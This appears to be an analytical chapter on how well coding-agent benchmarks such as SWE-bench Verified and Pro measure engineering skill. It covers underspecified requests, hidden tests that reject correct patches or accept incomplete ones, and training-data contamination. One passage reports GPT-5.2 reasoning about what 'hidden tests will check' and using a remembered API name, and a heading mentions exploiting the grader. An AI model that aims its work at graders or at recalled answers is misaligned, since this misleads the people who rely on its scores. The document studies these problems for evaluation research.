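Readers need information about each task to break down a score like this, but benchmark developers record it unevenly. Berndt and colleagues examined the task data of seven benchmarks and found that six listed the repository, four the programming language and only two the difficulty. Benchmarks also categorize tasks differently. SWE-Atlas sorts them by kind of work, such as refactoring, while SWE-bench Pro sorts them by area of knowledge, such as databases.

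Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, got around this by measuring the gold patches. They had been looking for a benchmark to test how well agents add features, and found that the available ones differed so much that they could not tell which to use. They analysed 2,487 tasks from two collections of issues, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite, and three collections of feature requests, FEA-Bench, FeatBench and FeatureBench. They described each patch on three axes:

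- Spread is how widely the change is distributed across the repository's files and folders.
- Novelty is the balance between added and removed code.
- Centrality is how closely the changed code is tied to the rest of the project. It combines the number of modules that import the code, the number that the code imports, how often developers have recently changed the files, and how large and complex the functions are.

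Novelty has the simplest formula:

novelty = (lines added) ÷ (lines added + lines removed)

A patch that adds 30 lines and removes 10 has a novelty of 0.75. A patch that only adds lines scores 1, and one that replaces 20 lines with 20 new ones scores 0.5. The name is slightly misleading because 30 lines of comments count as much as 30 lines of a new algorithm.

Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three axes. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite differed on all three, even though both consist mainly of bug fixes from GitHub issues and were built in similar ways.

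The feature benchmarks show how construction rules produce such differences. FEA-Bench selects pull requests that add new functions or classes. FeatBench includes only changes inside existing functions. FeatureBench deletes working code from a project and asks agents to put it back, so its gold patches are almost all additions and novelty is close to 1. All three are meant to test whether an agent can implement features. A company that mostly modifies old code would learn more from FeatBench than from the other two.

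Two benchmarks "differed" if the gap between them was statistically significant and at least a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers usually consider small. The result therefore shows that a shared label is not enough reason to treat two benchmarks as interchangeable, but it does not show that they have little in common.

The differences probably affect scores as well. Shayanfar and colleagues ran six combinations of model and scaffold on all the tasks, and runs succeeded more often on changes with low spread and low centrality. A benchmark full of single-file patches, like SWE-bench Verified, would then tend to give higher pass rates than one with scattered changes to heavily used code. The study can't isolate the cause, because the repositories, instructions and kinds of change all vary together, and more than half of the tasks come from FEA-Bench.

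These measurements describe finished patches and leave out how unclear the request was, how much the engineer had to know about the subject and what the organisation would allow. A benchmark could cover the full range of all three axes and still include no design work or code review.

### How much the request tells the agent

Benchmarks also differ from ordinary work in the information the agent is given. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared benchmark issues with requests from SWE-chat, a public collection of more than 6,000 sessions between developers and coding agents. They kept 718 opening requests that were written by a person and asked for a specific piece of work. They then used a language model to sort the contents of each request into categories. For a bug, the categories were the problem, the behaviour the user wanted, steps to reproduce the bug, details of the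 computer set-up, and anything else.

In 88% of the real requests, users stated only the problem, sometimes with an incidental detail such as a link or a date, compared with 7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Real requests are also typically casual, unlike the formal reports that are usual in the benchmarks.

To see whether this affects scores, Kim and colleagues built 381 families of tasks from the two benchmarks. Each family keeps the same task and gold patch but varies the wording of the request and how much it contains. They ran seven models in the same scaffold, three times on each version. Every model's pass rate fell with realistic requests, by 4.0 to 8.0 points, and by 6.4 on average.

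The order of the models changed too. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Kim and colleagues report the shift between MiMo and Qwen as statistically significant. But MiMo now leads Qwen by only half a point, and repeated runs of the same model typically varied by more than that, so the new ranking is much less well supported than the fall in pass rates.

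For four of the models, Kim and colleagues separated the effects of the new wording and the lost information. When they rewrote complete issues in a casual style and kept all the information, no model's pass rate changed significantly. Removing the computer set-up, the steps to reproduce a bug and incidental details also made little difference. When they also removed the description of the desired behaviour, pass rates on bug fixes fell by 8.0 points on average, and the drop was significant for all four models. For feature requests, leaving out the user's reason for wanting the feature lowered pass rates by 3.4 points on average, but the drop was significant for only one model.

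So these agents coped with casual language but lost points when they had to work out what the user wanted. The loss reflects a missing engineering skill if an engineer could have inferred the right behaviour from the surrounding code. But when the code left several reasonable answers open, an engineer would have asked the user. The agents received one message and could get no reply, and the hidden tests may have rejected a sensible guess. Kim and colleagues did not have engineers attempt the sparse versions, so nobody knows how much of the 6.4-point loss came from each cause.

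They conclude that leaderboard scores overstate performance on realistic requests. That seems right for an agent's first attempt at a short request, but developers in real sessions can correct the agent afterwards, which may help it complete some of the tasks it failed at first. The experiment also left out the strongest models available at the time, which may be better or worse at inferring what a short request doesn't specify.

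Some benchmark issues propose a fix as well as describing the desired behaviour. Bruno and colleagues found that 19% of the bug reports in Verified suggest a fix in words and 9% suggest one in code. They ran three models on all 441 reports and estimated that either kind of suggestion multiplied the odds of passing by three to four, after controlling for the difficulty of the task, the length of the report and the size of the gold patch. That estimate could still be misleading, because people may find it easier to suggest fixes for bugs that are easy to fix.

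They therefore took 65 reports that contained all the main kinds of information and deleted one kind at a time. Deleting the suggested fixes multiplied the odds of passing by 0.65. Deleting them together with any hints about where the bug was multiplied the odds by 0.42. For a task that an agent would otherwise pass half the time, the pass rate would fall to about 39% and 30%, respectively. It would barely change for tasks that an agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

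Researchers disagree about whether this help counts as irrelevant easiness. In 2024 Reem Aleithan and colleagues described suggested fixes in SWE-bench issues as leaked solutions. Brand and Denain consider them a feature of real bug reports rather than a flaw in the benchmark, because good reports in open-source projects often include a suggested fix and many projects' bug report forms ask for one. They add that people should keep these suggestions in mind when interpreting scores.

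Brand and Denain have the better argument if the construct is resolving issues as open-source users file them. The agent still has to judge whether the reporter's suggested fix is right, and in a SymPy issue they describe, the merged patch differed slightly from the reporter's proposal. But if the construct is diagnosing faults, the reporter has already done part of the work, and the agent gets credit for it. For someone who wants to know how an agent will handle short requests typed into a chat window, these issues provide far more help than the agent is likely to get.

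Helpful issue text probably affects agents' scores more than their ranking, because every agent reads the same issue. The RealSWE results are consistent with this, since the seven models lost a fairly similar share of their original pass rates, between 10% and 16%, without the extra information.

### What a narrow benchmark can claim

Benchmark developers can reply that they never promised to cover all of software engineering and need only make claims about what their tasks contain. Messick's *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments* (1992; journal version 1994) draws a distinction that helps to test this reply. In task-driven assessment, the assessor starts with a performance worth judging, and the score describes how well it went. In construct-driven assessment, the assessor starts with the knowledge or skill to be measured, works out what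 behaviour would reveal it, and then looks for tasks that bring out that behaviour.

Task-driven assessment makes sense when people care about the performance itself. Judges at a diving competition, for example, can score the dives fairly without inferring anything about the divers' other abilities. But as Messick observed in *Alternative Modes of Assessment, Uniform Standards of Validity* (1994), assessors more often use a performance to measure knowledge or skill.

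People nearly always use coding benchmarks in this second way. A team looks at the score because it has its own bugs to fix, and a laboratory publishes it because buyers will draw conclusions about their own work. A claim about only the benchmark's tasks would be of little use to either.

The more useful claim is that an agent can resolve issues like the ones in the benchmark. This claim still concerns a construct, though a smaller one, and it needs evidence that the tasks represent such issues. Even if Verified is meant to cover only small, clearly reported bugs in popular Python projects, Django's share of the tasks is a problem. The differences between Verified and SWE-Gym Lite also show that two collections of Python bugs can contain noticeably different work.

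A benchmark with realistic tasks still needs this evidence. Messick treated "authenticity" and "directness", two qualities people often praise in practical tests, as claims about validity that have to be checked. Authenticity is the claim that the test leaves out nothing important, and directness is the claim that nothing irrelevant affects the score. SWE-bench's issues are authentic in the sense that real users filed them, but using 500 real bug fixes instead of invented ones does not add code review to the test.

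There is still a good case for narrow benchmarks. Messick noted that complex tasks take so long that assessors have to choose between examining a few things in depth and covering a whole field. FrontierSWE has 34 tasks in five categories, ranging from scientific computing to AI research, and an average of about seven tasks per category is too few to show much about any one of them. Verified covers far less ground, but with more than 400 bug fixes it can give a fairly precise pass rate for that kind of work.

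A narrow score is also easier to act on. Brand and Denain argue that if agents reached very high scores on Verified, engineers could leave small fixes to them and concentrate on system design and new features. A team with many minor Python bugs would find that useful even if the agents were poor at system design. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a complex ability separately, and several narrow benchmarks with accurate labels could together show an agent's strengths. Someone would still have to decide which parts of software engineering to measure and which matter most for a given job.

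Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that current benchmarks measure the right parts of software engineering. They work at Tessl, a London company that has built its own system for coordinating coding agents, and they write that existing benchmarks grade "only a small part of what we build". They say developers now ask agents to define interfaces, upgrade the libraries a project depends on and choose between architectures. SWE-bench tasks leave out most of this because each one began with a clearly filed issue and ended with a cleanly merged patch. An agent can also pass every hidden test while damaging the codebase in ways a reviewer would immediately reject.

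An agent's patch can look nothing like the gold patch and still pass SWE-bench, so Gorinova and colleagues go too far when they describe the benchmark as grading a solution by its closeness to a single reference. The reference affects the grade indirectly, through tests that the project's developers wrote to accompany their own solution, and how much freedom those tests leave varies from task to task. Gorinova and colleagues accept that a reference solution is a reasonable standard when a task is specified so tightly that only one kind of answer makes sense. Many of the small bugs in Verified are probably specified almost that tightly, which supports using the benchmark for a narrow claim.

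Their objection is stronger for open-ended work, where good engineers would produce different designs. They propose grading such work on properties that any good solution should have, such as reusing existing code where possible and following the project's conventions. Automating this grading would require stating these properties precisely without dictating how to write the code, which Gorinova and colleagues consider the central open problem in evaluating coding agents. Benchmark developers who keep a single gold patch should at least declare which behaviours a solution must have and which are incidental to that patch.

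## How hidden tests reject correct work and accept incomplete work

SWE-bench has no list of required behaviours, and the lists in SWE-bench Pro have gaps, so in practice the hidden tests determine which behaviours count. These tests come from the same change as the gold patch. Developers wrote them to confirm that their fix worked and to catch later changes that broke it. The tests didn't need to accept other solutions, so they could check any detail of the fix, even the exact wording of an error message, which the same developer had often written.

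Developers also settle requirements in discussions the agent never sees. A maintainer may ask for more detail in a comment, and the answer then shapes the code and its tests, but the original issue is not updated. Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, read all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the discussions around them. In 12 tasks the reporter had supplied missing details later, and in six the pull request addressed a new problem raised in discussion.

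### Four kinds of defect

In its July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI sorted flawed tasks into four kinds. In Messick's terms, three kinds create construct-irrelevant difficulty and one creates construct-irrelevant easiness.

| Defect | What goes wrong | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require an implementation detail that the request leaves open | Irrelevant difficulty |
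| Tests of unrequested behaviour | The tests require something that the request omits and an agent could not reasonably infer | Irrelevant difficulty |
| Misleading prompts | The request points towards behaviour that the tests reject | Irrelevant difficulty |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only part of the requested change | Irrelevant easiness |

The task pylint-4551 has an overly strict test. It comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes and includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. In the issue, a user asked for pyreverse to read type hints, so that an argument declared as `a: str = None` would appear in the diagram as `a : String`. The gold patch did this with a new function named `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, but the hidden test file imports the function. If the function doesn't exist, Python stops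 with an import error before running any of the file's tests. An agent's code could therefore draw every diagram correctly and still score zero because the agent gave its function a different name. OpenAI points out that many valid solutions fail this way.

OpenAI tried to screen out tasks like this when it built Verified in 2024, but this one got through. Ganhotra calls such a requirement a hidden naming contract, a term that *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) adopts. Benchmark developers can avoid the problem by putting the names in the request, as SWE-bench Pro's developers do, but every name they add reveals part of the human design to the agent.

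Other strict tests are easier to miss. The task in django-11790 is to restore the maximum length on a login form's username field in the web page. The test requires Django to store that length as the integer 255. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes patches that store it as the text "255" instead, as another part of Django already does. These patches fail even though the resulting web page is identical.

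The SymPy task sympy-18199 has tests of unrequested behaviour. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p:

xⁿ ≡ a (mod p)

A user reported that `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` misses the root x = 0 when p divides a. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should return 0, because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17. The task description mentions only this bug, but the pull request closed three issues and also made the function work when p is not prime. The hidden tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two. Wang, Xu and He found 12 tasks in Verified where a pull request resolved several issues and the agent received only one of them.

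An agent can fail a hidden test because it followed a misleading prompt. One SWE-bench Pro task, from the security scanner vuls, includes an instruction to fall back on a directory's name when an application needs a name. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes two agents that followed this instruction and reported `Sample.app`. The hidden test requires `Sample` because the reference patch removes the `.app` ending, which the instruction doesn't mention.

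A task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, is worse. The project had implemented its "is not one of" operator to behave exactly like "is one of", and the maintainers later corrected the mistake. According to the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, the benchmark uses the tests from before the correction. They require "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4" to evaluate to false, so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails.

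### How many tasks reject correct solutions

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026, covered the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks: 35.5% had overly strict tests, 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the task did not request, and 5.1% had other problems.

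The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, though people sometimes quote it for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. The full share is probably somewhat higher, because the audit excluded the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, and some of those may have strict tests that o3 happened to satisfy.

Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated that only 5% to 10% of Verified was flawed. They started from 85 tasks that none of the five leading submissions had solved, examined 40 by hand and judged 14 (35%) invalid. They applied that rate to all 85 tasks and estimated an error rate of about 6% for the benchmark. Also applying it to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

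Both groups looked for flaws among hard tasks, but OpenAI had a larger pool of them and found flaws in more of those it checked. A rough calculation separates the two effects:

0.35 × 85 ≈ 30 tasks (6%)

0.594 × 85 ≈ 50 tasks (10%)

0.594 × 138 ≈ 82 tasks (16%)

The higher rate may partly reflect the number of reviewers, since six people are more likely than one or two to think of a valid solution that the tests would reject. The difference does not seem to come from laxer judging by Brand and Denain at Epoch AI. They were deliberately strict, and counted one task as invalid because the issue mentioned negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes.

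Aggarwal and Hu checked every task instead of only the hard ones. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the request and hidden tests for each task, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix by a competent developer would pass. They counted a task as overspecified only if both answers were no. On 206 tasks where earlier evidence suggested whether the task was overspecified, this method flagged 89% of the overspecified tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of all tasks in Verified and 35% of the public tasks in Pro.

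Those shares are higher than OpenAI's partly because the definition is broader. It covers any task whose tests would reject at least one reasonable fix, even if nearly every agent makes the choice that the tests require. Wang, Xu and He, who looked for mismatches between the issue and the pull request, found 68 affected tasks in Verified (13.6%). They put only one task in their category for exact wording or values missing from the issue, while Aggarwal and Hu rated 78 as requiring one valid choice among several.

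Even if a task's tests would reject some good fix, agents may not have written one. To check, Aggarwal and Hu took failed patches from the top 30 submissions to the Verified leaderboard, keeping only those that broke no existing behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the tests of the flagged tasks without seeing these patches. The loosened tests still had to fail on the unrepaired code, pass on the gold patch, and accept the patches that had passed before. Of 2,186 failed patches, 1,331 (61%) passed the loosened tests.

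Weakening any test lets more patches through, so the researchers also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Of the patches that had previously failed these tests, 29% now passed, most of them from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. When the model was allowed to leave unflagged tests unchanged, it did so for all 79 tasks. That result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model had also served as one of the judges.

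Some of the 1,331 patches are surely wrong too. In pylint-4661, a user asked Pylint to stop keeping data in a particular folder and follow a standard that puts it in `~/.local/share`. The hidden test requires the cache folder instead, and none of the 30 submissions passed it. All 30 passed the loosened test, but that test would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue justifies.

METR found a far lower rate of wrongful rejection in a study of whether maintainers would merge agents' patches. It showed maintainers 31 patches, covering 27 tasks, that had failed the hidden tests. Maintainers would have accepted a rejected patch for only one task (3.7%). By contrast, Aggarwal and Hu's 1,331 patches make up about 35% of all failures by the top 30 submissions.

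A likely reason for this gap is that METR's maintainers applied a higher standard. They could reject a working patch for poor code quality, and they accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had merged. A working patch that they disliked counted as correctly rejected. METR's agents also included older models, whose patches probably had more real mistakes. The choice of projects doesn't explain the gap. The maintainers came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, and Aggarwal and Hu flagged 22 of the 95 tasks from those projects, the same 23% as in the whole benchmark.

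The sample is also small, so a result of one in 27 is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 19%. METR used the result to support an assumption that the tests rarely reject work a maintainer would merge, and it is reasonable evidence for that. It is weak evidence of how often the tests reject code that does what the issue asked.

### How agents pass broken tasks

OpenAI ran an automated filter on the requests, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. AI agents with access to each codebase ran tests and examined failures, and a researcher made the final decision. This pipeline found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before seeing the pipeline's analysis, and found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

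Neither count includes flaws in the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. The engineers also saw the pipeline's analysis at some point, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. But a separate audit in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* also flagged 200 tasks, though not necessarily the same ones, so the overall size of the problem seems well established.

If broken tasks were impossible to pass, the highest possible score by the pipeline's count would be 531 ÷ 731 = 72.6%. Claude Fable 5 had scored 80.3%:

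passes = 0.803 × 731 ≈ 587

passes on broken tasks ≥ 587 − 531 = 56

The model probably passed more than 56 broken tasks, since 56 is the count only if it passed every task the pipeline did not flag as broken. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are sound, so at least 105 of the passes came from broken ones.

Low-coverage tests explain some of this, because an incomplete change can pass them. The pipeline flagged low coverage in 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks), and the engineers judged it the main problem in 9.4% (about 69). Even if Fable 5 passed all of those tasks, at least 26 of its passes by the pipeline's count, or 36 by the engineers', were on tasks with other defects, and most of those defects make a task harder.

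An overly strict test rejects some correct solutions but accepts others, so an agent can still pass it. A developer or agent that follows a project's conventions will often choose the same error type or list order as the person who wrote the gold patch. On Verified, the top 30 submissions passed 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, compared with 88% of the rest. Some other passes may occur because the model memorized the original fix during training, including details nobody could have guessed.

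A "broken" task in these audits is unfair but usually still possible to pass, so 72.6% was never a true ceiling. A score above it does not by itself prove that a model cheated or had seen the answers, but such a score does not measure the share of requests the model completed properly.

### Tests that accept incomplete work

The hidden tests for another SymPy task, sympy-22714, accepted an incomplete fix. SymPy refuses to create a point with imaginary coordinates, but a user found that it raised this error for whole numbers when automatic evaluation was off. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a patch by the agent CodeStory that stopped the crash and passed the hidden tests. But the patch also disabled a useful check, so only the human fix still raises the error when it should, and the tests didn't cover that case.

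The evaluation harness runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. If an agent's patch breaks something that only other test files cover, the harness won't detect the failure.

Researchers have tried to measure how often tests accept incorrect patches by writing more tests, and the result depends heavily on how thorough the added tests are. *UTBoost* (Boxi Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to generate extra tests and found 26 tasks in Verified with insufficient ones. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests for changed code that the original tests never reached, then generated plausible but incorrect patches and added tests to catch them. This exposed at least one wrongly accepted patch in 251 of the 500 tasks.

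The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents that had passed the original tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. Yu and colleagues found weak tests in 97 of 150 tasks sampled from Pro, and scores fell by 16.5 points on average.

These shares are many times larger than the 4% to 9% that OpenAI reported for Pro. OpenAI's reviewers looked for tasks whose tests missed so much of the requested feature that the task was unsound. But Yu and colleagues counted any task where even one accepted patch failed a new test, however obscure the input. Most real test suites would fail that standard, and so would many patches that maintainers merge.

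Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. Brand and Denain warn that adding a test only the gold patch can pass makes the task harder or even impossible. If Yu and colleagues added such tests, they would reintroduce the error that Aggarwal and Hu were trying to remove. Part of the 19.8% may be acceptable patches that differ from the human fix on a point the issue leaves open, and part of Aggarwal and Hu's 61% is wrong patches, so both figures are better read as upper estimates.

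Datacurve, a company that sells training data for coding models, measured both kinds of error in May 2026. It drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, ran ten combinations of model and settings three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) reports that Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. On 30 tasks from Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, the rates were 1.1% and 0.3%.

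Datacurve had an interest in this result because it was launching DeepSWE as a competitor to Pro. Its figures for Pro fit what others have found, but the comparison needs outside confirmation. *TestJack* (2026) partly checks it, reporting that in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, the reference solution does something that the prompt never mentions and that most successful models skipped. In the two cases it examines in detail, every audited patch still passed the official tests. DeepSWE's prompts are less complete than one might expect from tasks written from scratch, but this does not contradict Datacurve's claim that its tests rarely reject correct work.

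### Levels and rankings

A short formula shows how the two errors affect a score. Let q be the share of tasks that an agent truly solves, r the share of its correct patches that the tests reject, and w the share of its wrong patches that they accept:

pass rate = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)w

With Datacurve's rates for Pro, r = 0.24 and w = 0.085, this becomes 0.085 + 0.675q. An agent that truly solves 60% of the tasks would score 49%, and one that solves 80% would score 62.5%. Both scores are too low, and the gap between the agents shrinks from 20 points to 13.5, but the better agent still ranks higher. As long as r and w are the same for every agent, and the tests are more likely to accept a correct patch than a wrong one, grading errors change the scores but not the ranking.

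These rates evidently differ between agents. Even a perfect agent would score only 76% at these rates, but Fable 5 scored 80.3%. Either Datacurve's 30 tasks were unusually strict, or Fable 5's correct patches passed the tests more often than those of the models Datacurve had tried.

Pylint-4661 does not affect the order of the 30 leading submissions, since none of them passed it. Strict tests distort rankings when they pass one agent and fail another that did equally good work, because only the first happened to make the choice the tests require. If every patch that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests counted as a success, the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks each. Their original scores spanned only 43 tasks, so these uneven gains would change the rank of 28 of them. A submission using GPT-5.2 would gain 60 tasks and rise from 23rd place to 14th, while one called JoyCode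 would gain 33 and fall from 14th to 24th.

Removing faulty tasks has a milder effect. When Wang, Xu and He dropped their 68 mismatched tasks, pass rates rose by an average of 2.8 points. Of 131 agents, 84 changed rank, most by one or two places.

Counts of rank changes can overstate the damage from flawed tests, because the top agents' scores are so close that almost any change in scores reorders them. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong et al., 2026) checks this for weak tests on Verified. Marking the wrongly accepted patches as failures reversed the order of 8 of the 18 untied pairs of neighbouring agents. Removing the same share of passes at random also reversed about 8. Aggarwal and Hu made no such comparison, so many of the rank changes they report may also be due to chance.

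Stronger tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of the patches that had passed, depending on the agent, so the weak tests had helped some agents much more than others. With the stronger tests, the number of top-30 agents statistically tied for the lead fell from 23 to five.

There is strong evidence that strict tests, unrequested requirements and misleading prompts lower scores, and that low-coverage tests raise them. On Verified the two effects may be of similar size. Loosening the tests would add about 9 points to the median leading submission, and strengthening them would subtract about 15 points on average, though both figures are at the high end. An agent's total could therefore be roughly right even if the tests misjudged a large share of its patches. For rankings, the size of the gap between agents matters more than the type of defect. Neighbours in the top ten on Verified are at most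 1.4 points apart, which is too close for these tests to order them reliably. None of these corrections would move one agent relative to another by as much as 10 points, so they would not reverse a 20-point gap.

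## Passing by memory, lookup or exploiting the grader

A pass can mislead even when the hidden tests are sound. The agent may have recalled a fix from its training data, looked up the answer during the run, or got the harness to report a pass without solving the task. All three are construct-irrelevant easiness in Messick's sense, and recalling a fix is the closest to his sight-reading example.

### Evidence that models have seen the tasks

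SWE-bench takes its tasks from public repositories, and model developers train on the same repositories. OpenAI first noticed the effect of this overlap in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, is to add a way to stop a group of web forms from creating new records. The hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2" and that the code it was working on might be older. It added the parameter anyway, explaining that "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

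Knowing Django well is part of an engineer's skill, but an engineer working on this issue while it was open could not have known the name, because nobody had chosen it yet. GPT-5.2 still had to write a working feature, and memory may have supplied only the name. Remembering the name got the patch past an overly strict test, so the pass may be a fairer result than a failure would have been. The pass is still a problem for comparing models, since an equally skilled model that had never seen Django 4.1 would probably have failed.

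The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so memory could have added at most about six points to GPT-5.2's score through these tasks. The true figure is probably lower, because models sometimes pass such tasks without having seen the fix. Memory may also have helped on ordinary tasks, where a pass raises no suspicion.

OpenAI then looked for contamination more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the description, gold patch and tests for each task in Verified. GPT-5 then questioned three other models for up to 15 turns to see what they could recall. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each response contained beyond what GPT-5 had revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not leaked the answer, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples it published.

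All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks. GPT-5.2 was given a fragment of one issue's text and produced the exact fix, including the new condition and the method it belonged in. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from an Astropy patch word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of an issue and the corrected line of code from the task's ID alone. OpenAI concluded that every model it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. It published examples but did not report what share of the tasks each model could recall.

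*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) tested ten models for memorization by giving them only the name of a repository and the text of an issue, then asking which file needed changing. The best model named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On similar tasks from seven other popular Python repositories, such as pandas and PyTorch, no model scored above 53%.

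The gap probably doesn't come from issues that make the answer easy by mentioning the file. The share of such issues is about the same in both groups (27% and 26%), and the gap remained when Liang and colleagues removed issues that contained file paths or import statements. Within the SWE-bench repositories, accuracy was highest on Verified, lower on other SWE-bench tasks and lowest on newer issues. This suggests memory of both particular tasks and the repositories in general.

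In a second test, they deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked models to write them from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the runs of five consecutive tokens (words, parts of words or symbols) in the model's version also appeared in the real one. The overlap reached 35% on SWE-bench tasks but only 18% on tasks from other benchmarks. It also reached only about 18% on newer issues from the SWE-bench repositories, so general familiarity with those projects is unlikely to explain the higher overlap on SWE-bench tasks.

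A third test gave models the lines just before a change and asked them to continue the code. Depending on the model, the continuation exactly matched at least one block of the gold patch in 12% to 32% of the tasks in Verified. This is weaker evidence than the other two tests provide, because many gold patches are only a few lines long and a model could sometimes guess a block from the surrounding code. Liang and colleagues also ran the test only on Verified, with no fresh tasks for comparison.

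OpenAI's probes also found contamination in SWE-bench Pro, although the cases were much rarer than in Verified and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that laboratories now acknowledge the problem in footnotes to their own scores. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it noted evidence of memorisation next to the model's Pro score. Anthropic said when it released Claude Opus 4.7 that its screens had flagged some problems in Verified, Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual.

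### How much exposure raises a score

A model that can recite a fix might have solved the task without it. The effect of memory on a score depends on how the model would have done on the same tasks had it never seen them:

inflation = m × (p₁ − p₀)

Here m is the share of tasks the model has seen, p₁ is its pass rate on those tasks, and p₀ is the pass rate it would have had on them if it had not seen them. Contamination probes estimate m but give no information about p₀.

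In one such probe, from *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), experts revealed each issue to a model a piece at a time, without the code, and checked its answers for details it had not yet received. Every model tested showed clear signs of exposure on more than 65% of the tasks in Verified, and recalled parts of the patch or tests on more than 18%. This evidence of exposure does not show how much memory adds to a model's score. Suppose that m is 0.65 and the model passes 90% of the tasks it has seen. If it would have passed 85% of those tasks without having seen them, memory adds about 3 points to its score, but if it would have passed only 50%, memory adds 26.

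Comparing older tasks with newer ones is an indirect test for an effect of contamination, since older fixes have had more time to spread through training data. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Coding Agents Have Converged* for the ten highest-scoring submissions on the Verified leaderboard. Across the 500 tasks, the correlation between the year of the pull request and the share of the ten that solved the task was −0.069, with a 95% interval from −0.148 to +0.012. The agents did very slightly better on older tasks, as contamination would predict, but the interval includes zero. Even if the correlation were −0.148, a task's year would account for only about 2% of the variation in success (0.148² ≈ 0.02).

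This is good evidence that the leading agents' scores don't come mainly from the oldest tasks, but much weaker evidence against contamination in general, because the fix for every task in the comparison could have been in the training data. Every fix in Verified was public before SWE-bench came out in October 2023, and the leading submissions date from 2025. A model trained on all of Django's history may have memorized a fix from 2022 as well as one from 2015. Memorization could then raise its scores on both without producing any correlation between score and task age.

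The ideal comparison would use two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training data included the benchmark. A developer could train such a pair at considerable expense. Outsiders can't, but they can test a model on tasks that appeared after its training, as Chen and colleagues did with 110 recent issues from SWE-rebench, a growing collection. GPT-5.4-mini passed 46.8% of the tasks in Verified and 17.3% of the new ones. Memory may explain some of that gap, but the new tasks may also be harder. A low score on private code would be ambiguous for the same reason.

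Ganhotra cites an earlier comparison by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who reported in 2024 that models did better on short programming exercises that resembled their training data than on those that did not, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. That comparison has a similar weakness, because exercises that resemble a lot of existing code are probably also easier for a model that has never seen the answers.

Chen and colleagues avoided this by disguising the tasks in Verified. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's own files, classes and functions, reordered the functions within relevant files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behavior. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`. A translator converted the names in the agent's commands back to the originals, so the bug and the tests stayed the same. They ran the tests on the reordered and rewritten code to confirm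 that the bug remained and everything else still worked.

| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
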